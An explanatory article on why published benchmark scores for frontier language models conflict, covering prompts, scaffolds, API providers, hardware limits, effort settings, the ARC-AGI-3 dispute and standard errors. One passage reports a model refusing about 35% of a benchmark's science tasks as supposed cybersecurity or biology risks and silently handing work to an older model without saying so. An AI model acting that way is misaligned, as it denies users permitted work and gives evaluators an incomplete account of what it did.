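# Why benchmark results for frontier language models disagree, and how to judge which ones to trust

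## What a benchmark score is, and three ways in which scores disagree

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure and compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most comparisons that reach the public are of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and independent testers publish their own, often within days. Businesses consult these scores when choosing a model, and governments and journalists treat them as evidence of how fast the technology is advancing. The scores often conflict, sometimes for a trivial reason, such as a tester changing a setting, and sometimes for a deeper one, such as a test measuring something other than what its name suggests.

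In a typical case, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and evaluators ranked the two models in three different ways.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, computes an Intelligence Index from nine benchmarks. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) placed Astra second, behind Fable. Fable scored 65, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026), and Astra scored 62. The two models tied on another combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research institute Epoch AI, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

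Epoch's staff also gave both models tasks from their own daily work and graded the results by hand. Neither model met Epoch's standard for its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The research firm SemiAnalysis tests models on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

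| Evaluation | Date of report (2026) | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 17 November | 65 | 62 | Fable |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 27 November | level | level | neither |
| GDPx | 26 November | 16.4% | 19.3% | Astra |

These results can all be true even though they disagree. A published score depends on a series of decisions, and the evaluators made different ones at almost every step.

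### From one question to a published number

The example here is one item (a question or task in a benchmark) from HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard academic questions that makes up a tenth of the Intelligence Index. The item consists of a question and a reference answer, and the reference answers for all the items form the answer key. The steps that follow come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

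The tester first puts the question into a prompt, the full text that the model receives. Artificial Analysis includes instructions but no worked examples. The tester also chooses settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Artificial Analysis sets it to 0.6 for models that reason at length before they answer, unless the developer recommends another value. Other settings limit the length of the response and, for many recent models, control how much work the model does on a problem (the effort setting).

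In the November case, even the one clear lead on the two indexes depends on the effort setting. Fable scored 65 at its "max" setting, where it averaged 45 minutes per task, according to O'Shei. Mowshowitz observed that at the lower "xhigh" setting, Fable falls to 62 and ties with Astra. The prompt, settings, tools, time limits and hardware make up the test setup, which is everything in a benchmark run apart from the model and the items.

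The model then produces a response, and a grader decides whether it is right. The grader may be an exact-matching rule, test code, another language model or a person. If the answer key lists "1/4" and the model writes "0.25", an exact-matching rule would reject the response. For HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis has a language model judge whether the response is equivalent to the listed answer, so "0.25" should be accepted.

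A strict grader can give a model a lower score than guessing would. Blind guessing earns about 25% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, yet Epoch AI found that an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% over 16 runs. The score was low because the grader required the word "Answer" followed by a letter and gave zero to a response in any other form, even if it was correct.

Next comes the average. A correct attempt counts 1 and an incorrect attempt counts 0, so that

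score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

where pᵢ is the result of attempt i and k is the number of attempts. Artificial Analysis runs each HLE-Diamond question once, which makes k equal to 1,000. It runs each of 40 questions from CritPt, a physics benchmark, five times, which makes k equal to 200. Each of these two benchmarks carries 10% of the Intelligence Index.

One more correct answer on HLE-Diamond adds 0.1 points to the benchmark score and 0.01 points to the index. One more CritPt question, answered correctly on all five attempts, adds 2.5 points to the benchmark score and 0.25 points to the index. Fable's three-point index lead over Astra is therefore equivalent to 300 questions on HLE-Diamond or 12 on CritPt.

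The last step is the leaderboard, where a reader typically sees the model's name, perhaps an effort setting in brackets, and one number.

### The kinds of evaluation, and the benchmarks that recur

Published evaluations come in four main kinds: exam questions, agentic tasks, human preference votes and combined indexes.

The simplest benchmarks consist of exam questions. The model answers each question, and the grader compares its answer with the key. Three benchmarks of this kind often come up in disputes over scores.

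GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to be hard for educated people outside the field, even with a search engine. It was a standard benchmark for years, but it is not among the nine in the current Intelligence Index.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, from nearly 1,000 expert contributors. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made the benchmark. According to Epoch AI, they sent a question to human reviewers only if the leading models of the day had failed to answer it correctly. About 80% of the questions require an exact answer and the rest are multiple choice. HLE-Diamond is a refined version with 1,000 questions.

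FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of extremely difficult math problems, most of which Epoch keeps private. Its hardest level is Tier 4. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that its model of the same name scored 98% on Tier 4. This score is self-reported, meaning that the model's developer measured and published it.

In an agentic benchmark, the model acts over many steps in a computer environment. Software called a scaffold gives the model tools and runs it through these steps, and the grader usually inspects what the agent leaves behind. AutomationBench-AA, a component of the Intelligence Index, has 657 office tasks in simulated versions of products such as Gmail and Salesforce. A model earns credit for each objective it completes, but gets none for a task if it breaks one of the rules. GDPx and Epoch's work tasks closely resemble agentic benchmarks, although people grade Epoch's.

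SWE-bench Verified is the best-known agentic benchmark for programming. It consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. For each one, the model must change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Human reviewers screened the items in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in 2025, is a harder test of the same kind. Its tasks require larger changes to the code, and Scale AI keeps part of the test private.

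Human preference votes don't use an answer key. The Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a public website where a visitor types a request, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical procedure turns the votes into a rating for each model, much as chess federations rate players from their games. The rating describes how often people prefer one model to another, not the percentage of its answers that are correct.

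Some smaller tests also use human judgement. In AA-3D, graders compare interactive 3D scenes built by models, and Artificial Analysis rates Astra at 1318 and Fable at 1271. If the scale follows the convention for chess ratings, this 47-point lead means that graders prefer Astra's scenes about 57% of the time. The preference is real but mild, and four-digit ratings can make it look larger.

A combined index is one number computed from a model's scores on several benchmarks. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of those scores. The ECI comes from a statistical model that estimates one underlying capability from whatever results are available. Epoch AI states that the ECI's scale is arbitrary. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, and there is no maximum. The two indexes have no common unit, so a 62 on the Intelligence Index can't be compared directly with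 a 166 on the ECI.

### Three disagreements

People who say that benchmark results "disagree" may have any of three situations in mind, and the remedy differs for each.

A model can get different scores on the same test. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same benchmark on the same model 16 times and got a mean of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributes the ten-point gap to differences in evaluation settings, but it could not say which ones, because organisations that run benchmarks often do not report the prompt and temperature they used. In principle, someone could resolve the disagreement by matching the two setups step by step.

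Different tests can also rank the models differently, even within a single organisation's figures. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores for the earlier pair of flagship models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra leads by 166 to 164 on the ECI, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on the version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks.

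A model can even rank above its predecessor on one benchmark and below it on another. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper counterpart to GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 2 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Intelligence Index but 3 points lower on a separate index of coding agents. Rerunning either test more carefully might not remove the conflict, because the newer model may be better at some things and worse at others. In that case both rankings are right, and it is a mistake to ask for one overall ranking.

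Finally, a high score may not match usefulness at work. According to Hong, none of six models, including the top two on Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The previous pair of flagship models had fallen short in much the same way. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led on Epoch's work tasks, with an average of 65% of what the grading criteria required. A model can rank first on an index by beating its rivals and still fall short of a competent employee, which is the standard for Epoch's work tasks.

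Users' opinions add to this conflict, but they are harder to interpret. Mowshowitz reports mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra and argues that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Kan and colleagues agree that the model is unpleasant to work with and think complaints on social media reflect this, but they also think few of the people complaining have problems hard enough to test it.

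Whether understanding a request counts as part of the ability in question depends on the user. It probably doesn't for someone who can specify a task precisely and check the result, but it may be most of what matters for an office worker who types two vague sentences and expects a usable document. A benchmark with carefully written instructions will largely fail to measure that skill.

### Level and order

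In all three disagreements, two results may differ in level (how high a model scores) or in order (which model is ahead), and either can change while the other stays the same.

Two sets of ECI scores differ in level but agree on the order of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Lee lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. Mantell and Stewart's (2026) *The Epoch Brief*, dated 23 October, lists Fable 5.1 at 166 and still places GPT-6 Astra above it, tied for first with another model. Epoch warns that new results for some models can shift the values of others, because it fits the index to all its data at once.

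Changes to an index can have a larger effect. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 at its maximum effort setting on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, according to an Artificial Analysis announcement reposted by the newsletter The Code. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, which replaced several benchmarks, and the same model scored 57 at the same setting. Plotting both scores on one chart would show a four-point gain even though the model had not changed.

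A little algebra shows when a distortion affects the order. Let a and b be the scores that models A and B would get on a perfectly run test, and let x and y be what some distortion adds to each. The published gap is then

(a + x) − (b + y) = (a − b) + (x − y)

A distortion that changes both models' scores equally leaves the gap between them the same, however large the distortion is. Suppose that model A is truly 3 points better than model B. If leaked answers raise both scores by 8 points, both scores are wrong, but A still leads by 3. If the leak raises A's score by 2 points and B's by 8, B leads by 3. Only uneven distortions can reverse a ranking, and a small one can be enough when the leading models are two or three points apart.

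Which kind of error matters depends on what the reader wants to know. If every model's score is inflated by the same amount, someone choosing between two models can still rely on their order, but the inflation could mislead someone deciding whether any model can be trusted with a job, because that decision depends on the level.

### Which causes can produce which disagreement

Seven causes account for most of the conflicts between published results: test setup, chance, selective reporting, faulty answer keys and graders, contamination, saturation, and construct validity. Contamination means that a score is too high because the test items or their answers were in the model's training data, or because the model found them during the test. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Construct validity is the degree to which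 a score is evidence of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

| Cause | Same test, different scores for one model | Different tests, different order | High score, less usefulness at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test setup | yes | yes | yes |
| Chance | yes | yes, if the models are close | rarely |
| Faulty answer keys and graders | yes, if the key or grader changed between runs | yes | yes |
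| Contamination | yes, if the model had access to the answers in only one run | yes | yes |
| Saturation | no | yes | yes |
| Selective reporting | yes | yes | yes |
| Low construct validity | no | yes | yes |

Most of these causes can affect both level and order, but not equally. A wrong answer key tends to lower every good model's score by a similar amount, so it mainly affects level, unless some models have learned the wrong answers. Selective reporting favours whoever does the selecting, so it can distort order. Saturation mostly obscures order, because the differences between the high scores mean little, even though the scores themselves may well be accurate.

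The November disagreement is mainly between tests that rank two models differently, while Epoch's pair of results also shows a mismatch between benchmark scores and usefulness at work. Most of the causes in the table could still explain these disagreements. Chance is a more plausible explanation than readers might assume from scores reported to a decimal place. Astra's lead on GDPx is 2.9 points, or about six tasks out of 206 if every task counts equally. Luck could matter even more in Epoch's work tasks. Mantell and Stewart count only 11 in the October round, so each task is worth about 9 points of the average if all count equally.

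## Differences in how the test is run

Two testers can give one model the same questions and publish different scores because they used different prompts, scaffolds, ways of accessing the model, machines or limits on how long the model may work. Some of these choices matter much more than others. Rewording the instructions on a multiple-choice exam now changes a reasoning model's score by an amount that is hard to tell from chance, but a different scaffold raised one model's score on a set of puzzle games from 63% to nearly 100%.

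### Prompt wording and temperature

GPQA Diamond is one of the simplest benchmarks to run. The questions and their four answer options are fixed, so the tester only has to write the instructions around them and choose settings such as the temperature. But when Epoch AI compared four programs for running it, no two ran it the same way.

| Program | Instruction to the model | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
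| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | Think step by step; no required format | 0 |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Think step by step; end with "Answer:" and a letter | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Give the letter of the correct option | 1.0 |
| openbench (Groq) | End with "Answer:" and a letter | 0.5 |

Epoch then tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download (one of the four programs has the same name). The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Six points is about 12 of the test's 198 questions, and Epoch saw similar variation when it repeated a run without changing anything. Wording may still have some effect, but the test has too few questions to detect it.

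Older models were more sensitive to the prompt, according to Epoch. Yi-34B-Chat, which scored below blind guessing, is an extreme case. The unexplained ten-point gap between Anthropic's and Epoch's GPQA scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet also dates from 2024. Epoch now finds that developers' scores on GPQA match independent ones. Newer models are probably less sensitive because they reason at length whether or not the prompt tells them to, and follow formatting instructions more reliably.

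In agentic work the prompt can still make a large difference, since it may tell the model how to do the job as well as how to present the answer. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, it added a message telling the model to avoid needless test files and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI adapted the message from the instructions in Codex, its coding product, and says it did not optimise the wording for the test. Astra scored 64.5% on the extended version of the benchmark and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%, but OpenAI mentions the message only for Astra. The message could easily account for the 0.9-point difference.

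### Scaffolds

Besides supplying tools, the scaffold determines what instructions an agent gets at each step and how much of its earlier work it can still see. Epoch reports that switching only the scaffold changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Epoch considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up a benchmark, especially for weaker models.

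A scaffold can change the order of two models as well as their scores. In Terminal-Bench, an agentic benchmark, the model works by typing commands into a terminal. The version 2.1 leaderboard lists results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both in their developers' own scaffolds and in Terminus 2, a scaffold from the benchmark's makers.

| Model | Developer's own scaffold | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
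| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% |

Each model scores higher in its own developer's scaffold than in Terminus 2, but GPT-5.5 gains 5.2 points and Fable 5 gains only 2.7. As a result, GPT-5.5 leads by 0.3 points when each model uses its developer's scaffold, and Fable 5 leads by 2.2 when both use Terminus 2. The margins of error are about two points either way, so neither lead is secure, but someone who leaves out the scaffold could still report either model as the winner.

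LatchBio's *Why An Open Source Harness Outperforms Claude Code On Frontier Biology Tasks* suggests that the best scaffold for a model can depend on the task. The company, which tests models on biology tasks, ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and in an open-source scaffold called Pi. Pi scored 4.6 points higher on a benchmark of short tasks, and Claude Code scored 4.8 points higher on a benchmark of long ones.

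### Access to the model

Testers usually reach a model through an API, which lets one program send text to another over the internet. Many companies host the same open model, and in principle it should perform equally well wherever it runs.

Epoch ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, four times each, with everything else held constant. The scores differed between providers for every model. Some providers rejected requests because too many were arriving, some returned empty or cut-off answers, and some enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. In one case the effort setting didn't reach Amazon's service, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

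Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong, to show how much a bad connection can lower a score. It normally fixes such errors before publishing. A less careful tester might not notice them, because a response that gets cut off scores zero, just as a wrong answer does. Epoch also found that providers served a newer model, GLM-4.6, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Scores published in the first days after an open model's release, when interest is greatest, are therefore the most likely to be too low.

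The developer's own service can also offer more than one way to access the model. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified when testers use its newer Responses API instead of its older Chat Completions format, which many companies have copied. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own API and the Chat Completions format on tau-bench, a test in which the model interacts with a simulated user. Both companies want people to use their interfaces, but testers can check the figures by running the benchmarks both ways.

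A developer's safety filters can also affect the results of closed models. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the evaluators for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, found that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed over to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. A separate log recorded the switch but the response did not mention it, so anyone who read only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The evaluators therefore compared models both on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and on those it shared with Opus 4.8.

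Published tables sometimes combine results from different systems in one column. In OpenAI's comparison table for GPT-6 Astra, the column for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a cybersecurity score from Claude Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards. It also includes a health score for which Claude Opus 5 answered whenever Fable refused. OpenAI discloses both substitutions in footnotes, and they are reasonable ways to get a score at all. But a customer who buys Fable 5.1 will not get the system that produced the cybersecurity score.

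### Hardware

An agent installs software and runs programs on the tester's machine, so it can fail a task because the machine is too small. Hardware has little effect on exam questions, where the model only has to return text.

In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (February 2026), Anthropic measured how computing resources affect scores. It ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six configurations, from strict enforcement of each task's stated memory and processor limits to no limits. Scores at the two extremes differed by 6 percentage points. If resources made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

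The way the limits work is part of the explanation. Each task runs in a container, a sealed-off workspace with its own share of the machine. The tester sets how much memory the container is guaranteed and the ceiling at which the system shuts it down. If the two are equal, a brief spike in memory use ends the task, even when the agent is on course to solve it. Under strict enforcement, the infrastructure caused errors in 5.8% of attempts. The rate fell to 2.1% with three times the stated resources and to 0.5% without a cap.

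ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), which summarizes the experiment, explains that increasing resources up to about three times the stated amount mainly removed these spurious failures. Beyond that point, the extra resources also helped agents solve tasks they previously could not. An agent with plenty of memory can install a large software library and use it to solve the task. Under a tight limit, the same approach crashes, and only an agent that writes a solution needing less memory will pass.

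The choice of limit thus affects what the benchmark measures, because tight limits favour models that use resources sparingly and generous limits favour models that use a lot of them. Neither choice is wrong, but a 6-point spread is larger than the gaps between the top entries on many leaderboards, including the Terminal-Bench results above.

Anthropic recommends that benchmark makers specify the guaranteed amount of resources and the ceiling separately, and set them close enough together that scores at the two differ only by chance. Terminal-Bench has since adopted this method. For version 4.0, its makers ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose settings that did not affect the results. They report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. An earlier revision had already fixed the worst cases. Snorkel AI counts eight tasks whose limits were too low for even correct reference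 solutions to finish reliably.

Sometimes the tester cannot run all the items. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure difficulties. The missing 23 could have changed either model's score by at most 4.6 points, which is too little to reverse a 20-point gap between models but enough to reverse a two-point gap.

### Reasoning effort, limits and attempts

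A higher effort setting usually raises a model's score but takes more time and money, as it did for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists each model's highest score at any effort level. This fairly shows what a model can do, but a model's best results in different rows may come from different settings. A customer who uses one setting throughout should expect somewhat lower scores.

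Limits on time, steps or money can hide an ability completely. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On a version using flaws from June to August 2026, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, scored 5.5%. OpenAI attributes Sol's score to the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and reports that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into the limits less often. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI told *Fortune* that the 11.5% came from an effort level it does not sell. The turn limit may therefore explain only part of the difference between Sol's two scores. Astra is far ahead either way, but using the higher Sol score reduces the ratio between the models from about seven to about three and a half.

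The number of attempts also needs care, because testers can combine several attempts in different ways. Suppose that a model succeeds at a task 60% of the time and that its attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in three tries is

1 − (1 − 0.6)³ = 1 − 0.064 = 0.936, or about 94%.

The chance that it succeeds all three times is

0.6³ = 0.216, or about 22%.

A tester could truthfully publish 60%, 94% or 22% for this model. The 94% matters to a programmer who can run the code, see that it fails and ask again. The 22% is more informative for a company that wants an agent to handle refunds unsupervised, because nobody will be there to pick out the good attempt. Averaging several attempts leaves the expected score at 60% and only makes the measured score less subject to luck.

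Real benchmark results depart from the formula because some tasks are harder than others. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every task, four independent attempts would have brought it to about 96%. The shortfall shows that its failures were concentrated in tasks it almost never solves, so further attempts helped little. Astra rose from 88.0% to 99.2%, so it could solve nearly all the tasks, but not reliably. The single-attempt scores alone would not show this difference between the two models.

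### GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

A disputed result on ARC-AGI-3 involves all of these layers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with human players.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in the same table. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own scaffold, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance" and does not specifically target the benchmark.

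The two settings concern memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described them in July, after Sol's poor result. The model reasons privately before each move. The official scaffold discarded this reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped its oldest part. OpenAI's version keeps the private reasoning and replaces the record with a summary when it gets too long, a process called compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

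ARC Prize tested Astra both ways and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. One scaffold, the Standard harness, lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's two settings.

| Effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard scaffold | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
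| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Raising the effort setting from low to maximum adds 45 points without the adapter but makes almost no difference with it. This is probably because a model without the adapter loses its reasoning between moves and has to redo it each time, so its score depends heavily on how much reasoning it does per move. The effect of one part of the test setup can therefore depend on another, and any estimate of how much the effort setting matters on this benchmark has to specify the scaffold.

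Oddly, the standard scaffold results at the bottom of the table also show Astra doing twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so it is hard to tell whether this is a real effect. Its policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs went over that.

The older models in OpenAI's table ran on the standard scaffold instead, where Sol scored 7.8% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Opus 5 also ran at only one effort level because the testing window was short, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). TNW pointed out that the like-for-like comparison with Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, and admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the mismatched pair of scores.

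OpenAI's July experiment also allows a rough comparison with the adapter, in which Astra scores 99.9% and Sol 38.3%. It is rough because Sol played the public games, while Astra's score is from ARC Prize's semi-private set, which the public cannot see. Astra leads by 55 points if both models use the standard scaffold and by about 62 if both have the two memory settings, compared with 92 in the published figures. The improvement is very large by any of these measures, but the change of scaffold accounts for between a third and two fifths of the published gap.

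Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Opus 5 completed every level in its scaffold and scored 99.95%. TNW reports that Opus 5 also completed every level in a scaffold that Nvidia built. These results suggest that a near-perfect score did not require a model as strong as Astra. They don't show what Opus 5 would have scored with only OpenAI's two changes, since a vendor's scaffold may help a model much more than better memory does.

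ARC Prize's own list of scores, *Results*, also mixes scores from different scaffolds. Its ARC-AGI-3 column lists 99.95% for GPT-6, which must come from the adapter, and 7.78% for GPT-5.6, which comes from the standard scaffold. A chart of that column would not separate progress in models from progress in scaffolds.

### One scaffold for every model, or the best one for each

ARC Prize originally tested every model with the same bare scaffold and the same instructions, because it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model and not that of the people who build systems around it. In a test with Duke University, reported by the news site The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The engineers had in effect solved the first game themselves. Epoch also warns that if testers customise the scaffold for each model, they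 risk tuning it to the benchmark, and the scores become hard to compare.

OpenAI replies that a uniform scaffold can also be unfair. It trains its models to keep their reasoning during a long task, and they work this way in ChatGPT and Codex. A scaffold that deletes the reasoning therefore tests the models under a handicap they don't have in ordinary use. The Decoder also describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If it did, the seemingly neutral scaffold favoured Anthropic.

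François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, conceded much of this in July. In a response published in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out scaffolds that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. But he accepted general-purpose settings that are open to all API users and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

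Chollet's distinction is good because it depends on whether the help would carry over to a new task. OpenAI's memory settings would carry over, while the Duke scaffold would not, so OpenAI was entitled to use the adapter and publish the 99.9%. It was much less justified in printing that score next to 7.8% with only a footnote to explain the difference, especially since it had shown five weeks earlier that the same settings could triple Sol's score.

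Some people who accept Chollet's rule still disagree, because the two kinds of test serve different purposes. Epoch considers a standard scaffold usually good enough for comparing models, but recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much the best systems can do. Someone choosing a model to build into their own software may care more about the standard result, while someone buying a finished product should look for a test of that product. ARC Prize now plans to report both kinds of result, with labels.

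However, labels will not make old scores comparable with new ones, and rerunning old models is expensive. When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8, it changed the standard instructions to invite models more explicitly to carry notes forward. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The twelve Astra runs cost about $359,000 in total.

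## Chance variation, and when a gap between two models is real

Two testers who use identical test setups can still get different scores for the same model by chance. On a test with a few hundred items, the chance error in a score is often larger than the gap between the leading models. A reader can estimate this error from the score and the number of items.

### Two sources of chance

One source of chance variation is the choice of questions. GPQA Diamond could have contained a different 198 questions of the same kind and difficulty. A model might score several points lower on that set simply because it happens to cover facts the model doesn't know.

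The other source of chance variation is the model's answers. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to measure both with standard statistics. The paper treats the items as a random sample from a very large, imaginary pool of similar items. A model's true score is its average over the whole pool, and its published score estimates that average.

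Benchmark makers don't really pick items this way, and the pool doesn't always matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where only those questions count. But someone who looks up a GPQA score usually wants to know how well a model understands science, so luck in the choice of questions matters.

### The standard error of a score

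The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. If each item is marked right or wrong and the model attempts it once, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence range. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh items, about 95% of these ranges would contain the true score.

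For a model that scores 80% on GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. The 95% range is 5.6 points either way, from about 74% to 86%. The table gives the same calculation for benchmarks of other sizes.

| Benchmark | Items | Standard error at a score of 80% | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 4.9 points | ±9.7 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.8 points | ±5.6 points |
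| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points |

Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many items.

The formula is less reliable for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that the 95% ranges for 100-item tests contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is about 84% to 100% for a score of 20 out of 20.

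### What repeated runs can and cannot remove

Running a test several times and averaging the results reduces the luck in the answers but not the luck in the choice of items, since every run uses the same ones. Miller splits the variance (the square of the standard error) into two parts:

variance = (V + W / K) / n

Here V measures how much the model's chance of success differs from item to item, W measures the average randomness of its answers to a single item, and K is the number of runs. More runs shrink only the W term.

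In Miller's example, the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two runs reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. On 198 questions, the standard error would fall from 3.6 points with one run to 2.2 with ten, and more runs could not bring it below 2.1.

Epoch AI ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond 16 times and got a score of 55%, give or take 3 points. The formula gives a standard error of 3.5 points for a single run, so the 15 extra runs made the score only slightly more certain.

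The same reasoning applies to the ten-point gap between this score and Anthropic's. Both organisations used the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain the gap. Random variation in the model's answers adds at most 3.5 points to the standard error of one run, and far less to that of an average of 16 runs. The gap is therefore almost three standard errors even in the worst case, which supports Epoch AI's explanation that the settings differed.

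### How much an agent's score changes between runs

Agentic benchmarks are expensive, so testers often run them only once. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) object that many scores come from a single run of a random process and are reported with little indication of their uncertainty.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this uncertainty on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open models in two scaffolds, at both the recommended temperature and temperature 0. They ran each of these 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

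Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, the model Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4% in one scaffold. These are the extremes of ten runs, so two runs picked at random would usually be closer. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a run from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

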